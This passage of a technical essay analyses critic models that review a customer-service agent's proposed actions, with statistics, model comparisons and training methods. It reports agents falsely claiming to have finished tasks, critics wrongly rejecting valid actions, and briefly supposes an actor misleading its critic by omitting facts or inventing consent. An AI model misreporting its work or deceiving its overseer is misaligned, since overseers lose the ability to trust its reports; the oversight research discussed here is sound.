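Jiang and colleagues ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times, making 250 episodes with the critic and 250 without. The off-the-shelf Qwen3-8B critic raised success by 2.4 points, which is six episodes. To see how easily six episodes could arise by chance, let s₁ and s₂ be the success rates in the two conditions and n the number of episodes in each. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of the difference is

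√( s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₂(1 − s₂)/n )

The main text of the Asym-AC paper gives no error bars, but its success rates are enough to calculate approximate ones. The standard error for the airline result is about 4.5 points, so a 95% interval extends about 9 points in each direction.

| Critic and domain | Episodes per condition | Extra successes | Gain (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
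| Off-the-shelf, airline | 250 | 6 | 2.4 | −6.4 to 11.2 |
| Fine-tuned, airline | 250 | 10 | 4.0 | −4.7 to 12.7 |
| Off-the-shelf, retail | 575 | 23 | 4.0 | −1.2 to 9.2 |
| Fine-tuned, retail | 575 | 40 | 7.0 | 1.8 to 12.1 |

Only the fine-tuned critic's retail gain is clearly larger than chance on this calculation. The off-the-shelf critic has some further support, since success also rose in all three UserBench environments. If that critic had no effect, all five results would rise by chance about 3% of the time, so the evidence that it helps at all is stronger than the evidence for any single gain.

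The episodes aren't really independent, because five runs of the same task tend to resemble each other. The formula somewhat overstates the noise when estimating how the actor does on these particular 50 tasks, but it can understate the noise when estimating how the actor will do with new customers, since the 250 episodes cover only 50 different requests. A better method is to calculate the gain for each task, then repeatedly draw 50 tasks at random with replacement and see how much the average gain varies. This keeps the runs of each task together and makes each comparison within the same task.

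Detecting small gains takes far more data than these benchmarks provide. With a success rate near 50%, it would take about 6,800 independent episodes per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.4 points. Detecting a gain of seven points at retail's success rate would take about 630 episodes per condition.

A company with a simulator can reduce the noise by saving each conversation at the point where the critic first objects, then continuing it several times with the critic's comment and several times without it. The two groups differ less by chance because everything before the objection is identical. Comparing them measures the effect of the objections directly, much as randomised review does for whole kinds of call.

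### Stronger actors and faulty labels

The actor in Jiang and colleagues' retail tests failed three in ten episodes. Newer models fail less often. GPT-5.1 ranks first on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* page with a score of 80.0%, from a run dated 13 November 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* list in August 2026 with 91.9%, and it ranks first on LLM Stats' undated *Tau2 Telecom* list with 99.3%. OpenRouter runs the tests itself, while AnotherWrapper takes its scores from public evaluations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with each other or with Asym-AC's.

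The table applies the illustrative rates from earlier (r = 30%, d = 3%) to these scores.

| Domain | Highest listed score (%) | Failure rate (%) | Change with the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 80.0 | 20.0 | +3.6 |
| Retail | 91.9 | 8.1 | −0.3 |
| Telecom | 99.3 | 0.7 | −2.8 |

On telecom, even a perfect critic could add only 0.7 points. The entire gain in *Reinforced Agent* came from this domain, with a much weaker agent. A company's requests may be harder than the benchmark's, so the company should use its own failure rate.

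As scores approach 100%, mistakes in the benchmark make up a larger share of the remaining failures. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. Those flights cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It also made all the right changes to the records, but the benchmark failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", the figure in the label.

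No critic can recover a mislabeled task by making the agent more accurate, so wrong labels raise p and lower r. They can also raise d. If a label requires an action that the policy forbids, a critic that stops the action turns a recorded success into a recorded failure. Chen and colleagues, citing an audit by Cuadron and colleagues, report that small ambiguities in τ-bench's rules or targets can change whether a conversation counts as successful.

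Correcting a benchmark can also change which method looks best. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit in which this happened after the questions and reference queries of a database-query benchmark were corrected. Sierra has since made many corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, which it released with τ³-bench. Barres, who lists τ³-bench among his work, dates it to 18 March 2026. Anyone comparing a critic with published results should check that both used the same version of the tasks.

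Test examples can leak into an agent's instructions. The Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* withdrew its results for one agent design because the design's worked examples included tasks from the test set. A critic's prompt or training data could also contain test tasks, which would inflate its measured recovery rate.

Outside a benchmark there are no labels, and the agent's own account is a poor substitute. Advani, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, searched 9,876 τ²-bench conversations for cases where the agent claimed to have finished but the records showed otherwise. These made up 45–48% of failures in airline and retail, compared with 3% in telecom. Language models acting as judges systematically missed them. A company that measures success by reading transcripts would therefore underestimate p and might conclude that it doesn't need a critic.

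Evaluators should use the final records to decide whether each task succeeded, and a person should read the conversations where the two conditions produce different outcomes. In a pilot of 200 conversations, there might be 20 or 30 of these. The reader can then separate real disruptions from wrong labels and chance, and identify which of the critic's comments caused the real disruptions.

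## Choosing the critic: size, model family and distance from the actor

Jiang and colleagues compared four critics without fine-tuning: Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4, which was also the actor in every test. The table shows τ-bench success rates in per cent and UserBench scores multiplied by 100.

| Critic | Retail | Airline | τ-bench average | T-22 | T-33 | T-44 | UserBench average |
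|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.56 | 50.40 | 59.98 | 37.80 | 31.43 | 29.07 | 32.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.70 | 49.20 | 60.95 | 40.46 | 33.84 | 28.60 | 34.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.17 | 52.80 | 62.49 | 42.59 | 31.97 | 32.24 | 35.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.56 | 52.80 | 63.18 | 43.56 | 35.66 | 34.72 | 37.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.52 | 54.00 | 65.26 | 45.74 | 36.11 | 34.66 | 38.84 |

On both averages, larger Qwen critics score higher, and Claude scores below all three. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the critic need not be a highly capable proprietary model, and that larger critics tend to do better within a model family.

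The order has several exceptions. On T-33, the smallest Qwen does worse than Claude and barely better than no critic. On T-44, the 8-billion-parameter critic leads the 32-billion one by 0.06 points, equivalent to two recommendations out of 670 improving from correct to best. Claude also beats the smallest Qwen on retail, by three episodes out of 575. On airline and T-44, the actor does slightly better alone than with a copy of itself as critic.

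### How much of the ranking could be chance

The next table compares each Qwen critic with the Claude critic. The τ-bench intervals assume that episodes are independent, as in the earlier calculation for the airline tasks. The UserBench intervals assume that recommendations are independent and that the variance is the largest the average scores allow.

| Critic | Lead over Claude on τ-bench (points, 95% interval) | Lead over Claude on UserBench (points, 95% interval) |
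|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.5 (−3.5 to 6.6) | 1.3 (−1.3 to 3.9) |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.2 (−2.8 to 7.3) | 3.7 (1.0 to 6.3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3 (−0.7 to 9.4) | 4.5 (1.9 to 7.2) |

Chance could explain all the τ-bench leads. On UserBench, the two larger Qwen critics lead by more than chance would usually produce. But all the comparisons use the same Claude runs, so if those runs happened to go badly, every Qwen critic would look better than it is.

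The evidence that size helps is also modest. Increasing the critic from 4 to 32 billion parameters adds 2.8 points on τ-bench and 3.2 on UserBench, but only the UserBench gain is clearly above zero. Going from 8 to 32 billion adds 2.1 and 0.9 points, both well within the noise. On retail, the untrained 32-billion-parameter critic scored the same as the fine-tuned 8-billion one. Size doesn't always help trained critics either. Vasudev and colleagues found that their 14-billion-parameter critic predicted failure no better than one with 0.6 billion.

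### Why Claude might be a poor critic of Claude

Claude differs from the Qwen critics in two ways at once, because it is much larger and it is identical to the actor. Jiang and colleagues didn't test a large critic from a third family, so their results can't show which difference matters. There are several possible explanations:

- **Shared blind spots.** The critic misreads the same clause that the actor misread.
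- **Leniency toward its own text.** The critic could recognise the error but is too ready to accept wording and reasoning like its own.
- **Poor checking in general.** Claude Sonnet 4 may be a weak checker of anyone's work.
- **Too many or too few objections.** The critic may tell good proposals from bad ones well enough but object at the wrong rate.
- **A prompt that suits Qwen.** All the critics worked from the same kind of instructions, which may get better reviews from one model than another.
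- **Chance.** This remains possible, especially on τ-bench.

Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because a critic that rarely objects can produce the same gain as one that objects constantly. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many errors each critic caught or how many sound actions it rejected.

In another experiment, they adapted CRITIC, an earlier self-correction method, so that Claude reviewed its own proposals at the same turns, with worked examples of critiques to follow. It averaged 61.3% on τ-bench and 36.2 on UserBench, slightly above the Claude critic. Both differences are within the noise, but the prompt could account for part of the gap.

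### Which errors models share

A critic from another family helps only if it recognises errors that the actor doesn't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

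Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only 2.2 percentage points in the first dataset and 6.6 in the second. Accuracy had a larger effect than a shared developer in the first dataset, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 points more often. More accurate models made more similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. Choosing another developer's model therefore gives the company only partial protection against shared errors.

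To compare models fairly, one has to allow for the agreement that accuracy produces by itself. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

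If the two models actually agree in this sense on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each option. When a proprietary model's probabilities aren't available, one can assign a probability of 1 to the option it chose.

Nine models then judged answers from other models without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The effect was stronger for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes that were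 more alike, even when they came from different developers.

This gives a small critic a possible advantage, because its errors may be less similar to a strong actor's than another strong model's errors would be. This helps only if the critic knows enough to recognise the actor's error. Goel and colleagues' results come from multiple-choice questions, and they are correlations, so they don't establish that similarity causes leniency.

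#### Checking one's own answers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, comparing how well models check their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. Like *Mind the Gap*, it measured how much accuracy rises when only the answers the verifier accepts are kept. The gain was largest when models checked answers from other families and smallest when they checked their own. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own.

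The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If Claude works similarly, having the same model check its answers again would add little.

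Some of the difference between families may have a simpler cause. When a strong model checks other families, it mostly sees answers from weaker solvers, which have more room to improve and make errors that are easier to spot. *Verification Mirage* (2026) addresses this problem more directly by having six models judge every wrong answer that any of them had given to a set of medical image questions. After adjusting for how readily each model accepts answers and how easily each model's errors go undetected, it found that every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors.

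There is also evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 is simply a weak checker. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, found it much less able than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to verify solutions, and unable to identify errors in stronger models' work. All three models, including Claude, found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. On these problems, how hard an error was to spot seems to have mattered more than which model made it. Customer-service policies are much easier to read than frontier mathematics, so the ranking may not carry over.

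#### When the same model can help

A model can still be a useful critic of its own work. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists four possible advantages: comparing several attempts, concentrating on one claim, looking up evidence about that claim, and using checks learned from earlier failures. Asym-AC's Claude critic can only concentrate on one claim, because it receives a single proposal, can't look anything up and keeps no record of past mistakes. Giving it some of the other advantages would be a fairer test of a same-model critic.

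*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026; not the Song who is first author of *Mind the Gap*) compared same-model and cross-model review on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. On a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false findings, a fresh session of Opus scored about as well as GPT-5.4, a top model from another developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from a third developer, scored no higher than Opus.

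The reviewers found partly different errors. Of the errors that either Opus or GPT-5.4 found, both found 41%, compared with 52% for two sessions of Opus. Together, one review by each model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by Opus found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining the two models. Song also describes the same-model records as unverified, after excluding one run of doubtful origin. The evidence is weak, but it gives some reason not to choose a critic for its model family alone.

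Several critics with shared errors also add less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, it gives about 3.5. Using a different kind of model may not solve the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper model built specially for judging.

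### Data that would separate the explanations

Finding out why Claude did worse would require every critic to judge the same stored proposals from at least two actors, and a person to judge each proposal too. The catch rate is the share of faulty proposals that a critic rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound proposals it rejects. The table shows the pattern expected under each explanation.

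| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Shared blind spots | Claude misses more of its own errors than equally difficult ones by another actor, even after rewording |
| Leniency toward its own text | The same, but rewording removes most of the difference |
| Poor checking in general | Claude misses errors at a similar rate whichever actor made them |
| Too many objections | Claude's catch rate and false-alarm rate are both high |
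| Too few objections | Both rates are low |
| A prompt that suits Qwen | Adjusting the prompt on separate cases helps Claude more than Qwen |
| Chance | The gap disappears in new runs |

The rewording would have to cover the actor's earlier messages in the conversation as well as the proposed tool call, because the call itself contains little wording that a model could recognise as its own. It would also have to keep the facts the same. More than one explanation may be true, since a critic can both share the actor's blind spots and object too often.

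### Critics much weaker than the actor

A small critic from another model family may avoid some of the actor's blind spots, but it is also less able to judge what it sees. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied much the same problem in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using Gemini Pro 1.5 as a strong adviser and several equal or weaker models as judges. In one arrangement, the adviser chose one of two answers to a question and argued for it, and the judge then decided.

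Judges were accurate when the adviser was right but poor when it was wrong. A critic faces the same risk if it reads the actor's justification along with the proposed action. When a second adviser argued for the other answer, the judges caught more wrong choices but also rejected more right ones. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better after reading both arguments than when answering unaided. It is close in size to Asym-AC's main critic but belongs to an older generation of models.

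Some questions were about an article that only the advisers could see. Judges of every strength did best when they could read the article themselves. This further supports giving the critic the booking record itself. A company could also test a version in which the critic sees the proposed call and the records but not the actor's argument for the call.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critique helps a weaker judge. In each of five pairings, a strong model answered a coding or logic problem and separately criticised its own answer. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right. The critique improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

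In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism without checking it. Because the two conditions were always met or missed together, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairings also show that a model can write useful criticism of its own answers, at least when a different model makes the decision.

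In Asym-AC, the actor acts as the judge because it decides what to do about an objection. A company can apply the same test by having the actor judge its own stored proposals. If a small critic is less accurate than the actor on this task, it may still help with particular checks where the actor makes careless errors. The company should know which checks those are before relying on the critic.

### What happens when the actor improves

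Jiang and colleagues tested only Claude Sonnet 4 as the actor, so their results don't show how the same critics would do with a stronger one. *Mind the Gap* found that verification helped less as the generator grew, and *Hard2Verify* found that stronger models' errors were harder to catch. Elasky and colleagues cite results from four oversight games in which supervision succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

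False alarms may also become a bigger problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge underrated models that were more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A critic that is given the policy has more information to judge by, but it could still reject a correct action that it isn't capable enough to evaluate.

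Suppose a hypothetical critic catches 60% of faulty proposals and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. If 20% of the actor's proposals are faulty, 75% of the critic's objections will be right. If a better actor makes only 5% faulty proposals, only 39% will be. If the remaining errors are also harder to detect, so that the critic catches 40% of them, the figure falls to 30%, and the actor would have to ignore most of the objections it receives.

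The decline may differ between kinds of check. Comparing a payment method with a clause doesn't get harder when the actor improves. But if a better actor stops making payment-method mistakes, the critic has none to catch, and the remaining errors may require a search to detect. A company can also replace the critic with a newer open model.

τ-bench and UserBench contain honest mistakes. The actor misreads a rule or overlooks a preference, and it has no reason to hide this from the critic. An actor that tried to mislead its critic could leave out a relevant fact or invent a customer's consent, and the benchmark gains don't show that a small critic would notice. Kenton and colleagues did instruct advisers to argue for wrong answers, but the advisers were models that their developers had trained to be honest, which may have made them less convincing.

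### A procedure for selecting a critic

A company can narrow its choice of critic before running any new conversations if it has a set of the actor's past proposals and someone who knows the policy.

1. **Collect proposals from the turns that the critic will review.** Label each as sound or faulty by checking it against the policy and the records. The outcome of the conversation isn't enough, because a conversation can fail for reasons unrelated to the proposal. About 100 faulty and 200 sound proposals would measure a 60% catch rate to within 10 points and a 5% false-alarm rate to within three.
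2. **Shortlist models from at least two families.** Include two sizes from one family, to see whether the larger model is worth having. Add the actor itself as a baseline and, if possible, a large model from another developer, to separate the effect of size from the effect of sharing a family.
3. **Replay the proposals.** Give every critic the same policy, conversation and records, cut off at the moment of the proposal so that none of them sees what happened next. Adjust each critic's prompt on a separate batch first.
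4. **Compare catches and false alarms at the real error rate.** The test set contains far more faulty proposals than live traffic will, so its overall accuracy can favour the wrong critic.
5. **Read the errors that each critic missed.** If the best two critics miss the same ones, using both will add little.

Step 4 can change which critic to choose. Suppose critic A catches 70% of faulty proposals and wrongly rejects 12% of sound ones, while critic B catches 50% and wrongly rejects 3%. The table shows how each would handle 1,000 live proposals.

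| Faulty proposals | Critic A: caught / false alarms | Critic B: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 / 108 | 50 / 27 |
| 40% | 280 / 72 | 200 / 18 |

This comparison assumes that the actor repairs every error a critic catches, and that a false alarm does harm only when the actor acts on it. When 40% of proposals are faulty, critic A is better even if the actor acts on every false alarm. When 10% are faulty, critic A is better only if the actor acts on fewer than about a quarter of the false alarms.

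A replay can't show how often the actor does so, because the conversation stops at the critic's verdict. The best one or two candidates should therefore enter a live test that counts recoveries and disruptions. If the company later changes its actor, it needs to repeat the comparison with new proposals.

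## Training the critic on the actor's own failures

The critic is the only model in the system whose weights a company can change, so the company can train it instead of using an off-the-shelf one. Ordinary customer-service dialogues are not enough for this training because they contain no reviews of the assistant's replies. Jiang and colleagues produce these reviews by running an untrained critic alongside the actor and saving what it writes in conversations that end well.

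### From old dialogues to training pairs

Their pipeline has six steps:

1. **Recover the task.** A language model reads a successful dialogue between a customer and some other assistant, and infers what the customer wanted. The dialogue also supplies a success test, such as whether the agent took the required actions correctly.
2. **Run the actor alone.** The actor attempts the task five times.
3. **Keep the hard tasks.** A task is hard if the actor fails it at least twice.
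4. **Add the critic.** The actor and critic attempt each hard task five times together.
5. **Keep the useful runs.** A run stays if it succeeds and the critic objected at least once.
6. **Cut the runs into pairs.** Every review in a kept run becomes a training example. The input is the conversation so far and the proposed action, and the output is the critic's comment. Approvals go in as well as objections.

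For τ-bench, Jiang and colleagues took the dialogues from an open synthetic dataset, while UserBench has its own training tasks. A company could start from its logs, but it would also need a simulated customer and a working copy of its tools, because steps 2 and 4 create new conversations.

A success test taken from one dialogue may accept only the route that the original assistant took and fail other valid runs. This would make tasks look harder than they are and discard good reviews. Five runs also give only a rough measure of difficulty, since an actor that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has an 8% chance of failing at least two of them.

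The table shows what the pipeline produced.

| Benchmark | Runs kept | Reviews | Objections | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | 403 | 2,363 | 713 | 30% |
| τ-bench retail | 171 | 1,184 | 259 | 22% |
| UserBench | 1,061 | 2,122 | 1,709 | 81% |

(Another table in the paper lists only 1,438 UserBench samples, without explaining the difference.)

The share of objections on UserBench is high partly because the filter keeps only runs with at least one objection. Each run has exactly two reviews, so the share can't fall below half. The figures imply that the critic objected both times in 648 of the 1,061 runs. Frequent objections suit an actor that usually recommends the wrong option, as Claude 4 Sonnet does on this benchmark. With a better actor, a critic trained on these examples might object far too often.

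### Why this is filtered self-imitation

The critic learns from comments it wrote itself during step 4, not from comments by a human or a stronger model, and the final score determines which ones to keep. Using the critic's own comments saves the cost of annotation and means that the examples concern mistakes the actor actually makes.

The stated objective is to maximise the expected score E[R(τ)]. The actor and the simulator don't depend on the critic's weights θ, so the gradient of this objective is

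∇E[R(τ)] = E[ R(τ) · Σ ∇ log C_θ(cₜ | hₜ, âₜ) ]

where the sum covers the reviews in one conversation. Fine-tuning instead maximises

Σ log C_θ(cₜ | hₜ, âₜ)

over the reviews in the kept conversations. If scores are 0 or 1 and the filter removes only failures, the first small training step has the same direction in both cases. After that the two diverge, because training on the expected score would require new conversations with the changed critic, while fine-tuning goes over the old ones several times. Jiang and colleagues also remove easy tasks and successful runs without an objection.

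Training therefore makes the critic more likely to repeat what it wrote in successful runs. This can make a rare good objection more common, but it can't add one the critic never made. If the untrained critic overlooks a rule in all five attempts at a task, no example from that task will teach it the rule.

### What fine-tuning added

Jiang and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B critic for airline, one for retail and one for all of UserBench. They used LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and learns a small correction to it:

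W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

B has r columns and A has r rows. With the paper's settings of r = 16 and α = 32, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Training used a dropout of 0.1, the AdamW optimiser, a warm-up over the first 8% of training and gradient accumulation over 16 steps. Training ran for 5 to 15 passes over the data, with learning rates from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. The paper mentions no separate validation tasks for choosing among these settings. If the choice depended on test scores, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

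Fine-tuning raised average success on τ-bench from 63.18% to 65.46% and the average UserBench score from 0.380 to 0.418. The table breaks down these results and adds a comparison with the untrained 32-billion-parameter critic. UserBench scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

| Test | Fine-tuned 8B | Gain over untrained 8B | Lead over untrained 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 76.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
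| Airline | 54.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| T-22 | 46.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| T-33 | 41.6 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| T-44 | 37.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

All five scores rose, but the gains on τ-bench amount to only 17 of 575 retail episodes and four of 250 airline episodes. Under the same assumptions as the earlier critic comparisons, the 95% interval for the average gain is −2.8 to 7.3 points on τ-bench and 1.1 to 6.5 on UserBench, so chance is unlikely to explain the UserBench gain. The trained critic led the untrained 32-billion-parameter critic by 0.2 points on τ-bench and 2.9 on UserBench (95% interval 0.2 to 5.6). It therefore did about as well as a critic four times its size, and possibly better on UserBench. These intervals don't include variation between training runs.

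### What the filter lets through

The filter checks that a run succeeded and that the critic objected, but not that the objection contributed to the success. Suppose the actor succeeds at a task 60% of the time on its own, and the critic objects to one valid call in every run, but the actor ignores the objection. About 60% of the joint runs will still succeed and pass the filter, and the critic will learn from them that its needless objections were correct.

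A wrong approval can enter the data the same way if the actor later notices the mistake. A right verdict with a wrong reason, like the one in the Las Vegas booking, can too. A similar run during data collection would teach the critic to misread the rule.

The training data excludes failed runs, so the critic learns nothing from them. In some of these runs, the critic may have made a sound objection that the actor ignored, or the actor may have made a different mistake later. Runs that failed because of a needless objection are also excluded, so the data has no examples that teach the critic to avoid such objections. Tasks that the actor handles reliably are missing too, although these are where a critic could spoil the most successes. The approvals in hard tasks only partly make up for this.

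The paper is also inconsistent about which runs it keeps. In the main text, any successful run with an objection qualifies, but the pseudocode in the appendix appears to require that all five joint runs succeed. If each run has a 70% chance of success and the critic objects in every run, the main text's rule keeps an average of 3.5 runs per task. The stricter rule keeps all five runs for 17% of tasks and none for the rest, an average of 0.8 per task. The stricter rule would also favour tasks that are easy once the critic is present.

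The text's version seems more likely for UserBench, where the average score with an untrained critic is only 0.38. The stricter rule would require the best option for both travel aspects in all five runs of a task that the actor often fails on its own.

A company can fix some of this without changing the training method. It can continue each conversation with and without the critic's objection, as in the earlier test of a critic's effect, and keep only the objections that raise the success rate. Ten continuations each way are enough to distinguish 90% success from 30%, but not 70% from 60%. A cheaper filter drops every objection after which the actor repeated the same call. This removes objections that changed nothing, but also some sound ones that the actor wrongly ignored. Adding approvals from tasks the actor already handles well would give the critic more practice at leaving good actions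 alone.

### Labelling each action

In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took their training labels from a stronger model. They ran Qwen3-32B five times on each of 500 τ-bench retail training tasks and kept all 2,500 runs, including the failures. A group of prompted models then judged every action. Some identified the relevant rules and tools, others checked for invented information, policy violations and wrong tool choices, and a final one combined the findings. An action counted as valid only if it passed all three checks.

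These judges can see information that the critic never gets, such as the correct sequence of actions, but they are told to judge each action by the information available to the agent at the time. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters then learn to write the explanation and the verdict from the conversation alone. A needless objection no longer counts as correct just because the run succeeded, and a failed run can supply examples of both good and bad actions.

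The critic can still inherit the judges' mistakes. In the check for invented information, the judges are instructed to flag an argument whenever there is doubt and to accept it only if it appears word for word in the allowed sources. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that invented values often appear elsewhere in the conversation, so this check could miss many of them while rejecting sensible inferences.

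Training reduced false alarms. By Saeidi and colleagues' counts, GPT-4.1 as an untrained critic wrongly rejected 46.8% of all the actions it judged and correctly accepted 24.0%, so it rejected about two-thirds of the valid actions. By the same calculation, the trained 4-billion-parameter critic rejected 18% of valid actions and the 8-billion one rejected 15%. The comparison may favour the trained critics if the judges used to train them also decided which actions were valid.

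Despite fewer false alarms, the small trained critic left the actor's single-run success rate almost unchanged. With Qwen3-32B as a fixed actor, that rate averaged 31.7% over four domains without a critic, 22.8% with GPT-4.1 as the critic and 31.8% with the small trained critic. The average chance of succeeding in all four of four runs rose from 11.5% to 15.9%. The next table shows where that rise came from.

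| Domain | Tasks | One run: alone → with critic (%) | All four runs: alone → with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 114 | 33.0 → 35.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| Airline | 50 | 29.6 → 26.5 | 15.2 → 12.0 |
| Telecom | 18 | 36.1 → 33.3 | 16.7 → 16.7 |
| Telehealth | 20 | 28.0 → 32.5 | 6.0 → 25.0 |

Nearly all of the gain came from telehealth, which has 20 tasks. Retail, the only domain in the training data, improved by about two points on each measure.

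Saeidi and colleagues report a larger rise for the 8-billion-parameter critic, to 19.5%, but that figure is doubtful. The appendix gives identical results in all four domains for this critic paired with Qwen3-32B and with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter actor. Such different actors are very unlikely to match exactly, and one set of results is probably a copy of the other.

The fine-tuned actor comes from a further stage, which a company with a proprietary actor can't use. The trained critic reviews new runs on the same 500 tasks, and a small actor is then trained on the successful runs, with the critiques included. Running without a critic, the resulting 8-billion-parameter actor solved 30.0% of retail tasks, compared with 27.6% for one trained on successful runs that had no critiques. On airline tasks, it solved 9.5%, compared with 13.5% for the original model, so training on retail critiques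 made it worse at related tasks.

#### Pass and fail as the label

The outcome of the whole run is a simpler source of labels. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) train a 30-billion-parameter model to judge whether a coding agent's finished run solved its task, using software tests to determine the correct verdict. First, GPT-5.5 compares a successful and a failed run at the same task and explains why one succeeded and the other failed. The smaller model trains on 10,390 of these explanations. It then trains on the other runs by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

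| Stage | Accuracy | Successful runs recognised | Failed runs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After the explanations | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

About 66% of the test runs succeeded, so a model that always answered "solved" would match the accuracy in the middle row. The explanations mainly stopped the model from approving nearly everything, and reinforcement learning then restored its ability to recognise good runs. It still misses over a third of the failures.

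This verifier judges completed runs rather than advising an agent during one, but its training shows how to use failures that Asym-AC discards. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) is closer to a critic because it trains a small advisor. It keeps the large model fixed, works out after a run which advice would have made the task succeed, and fine-tunes the advisor on that advice.

### Learning from better and worse answers

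In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to correct answers, using preference pairs (a better and a worse answer to the same question). They used it without retraining on 11 large models, including some available only through an API. Its successor, *Stream Aligner* (2025), corrects one sentence at a time. It copies good sentences and rewrites bad ones, and the large model continues from the corrected text.

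Both replace the large model's words with a small model's. That may be acceptable for tone or safety. Ji and colleagues measured helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Replacing the large model's output is riskier for a booking call, where the small model would need to find the right action itself.

Preference pairs can also be pairs of comments. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), which Polezhaev and colleagues describe in their survey of related work, trains critics for coding agents on a teacher's feedback and on preferences ranked by a judge. A company with a simulator could rank comments by their outcomes instead of using a judge. It could save a conversation at one proposal, sample two comments, continue the conversation several times from each, and prefer the comment that led to more successes. Estornell and colleagues used much the same procedure to train an actor and critic together.

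### Rewarding a comment for what the actor does next

Reinforcement learning removes the need for anyone to write or rank comments. The small model writes a comment, the fixed model responds, and the quality of the result becomes the comment's reward. Training updates only the small model, so the fixed model can be accessed through an API.

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) trained a critique generator this way to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times the generator's size, revise its own outputs. *Retroformer* (2023) applied PPO to a small local model that writes reflections on an agent's failed attempts and adds them to the agent's prompt. Like Reflexion, it requires the agent to attempt the same task again.

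*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) trains a small model to write advice for each request. Usually the large model receives the advice before it answers, so the advisor must anticipate errors without a proposal to check. Polezhaev and colleagues report that advice arrived every five steps in the coding experiments. Because the reward depends on the whole response, it is hard to tell which of several pieces of advice helped.

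#### Comparing comments from the same point

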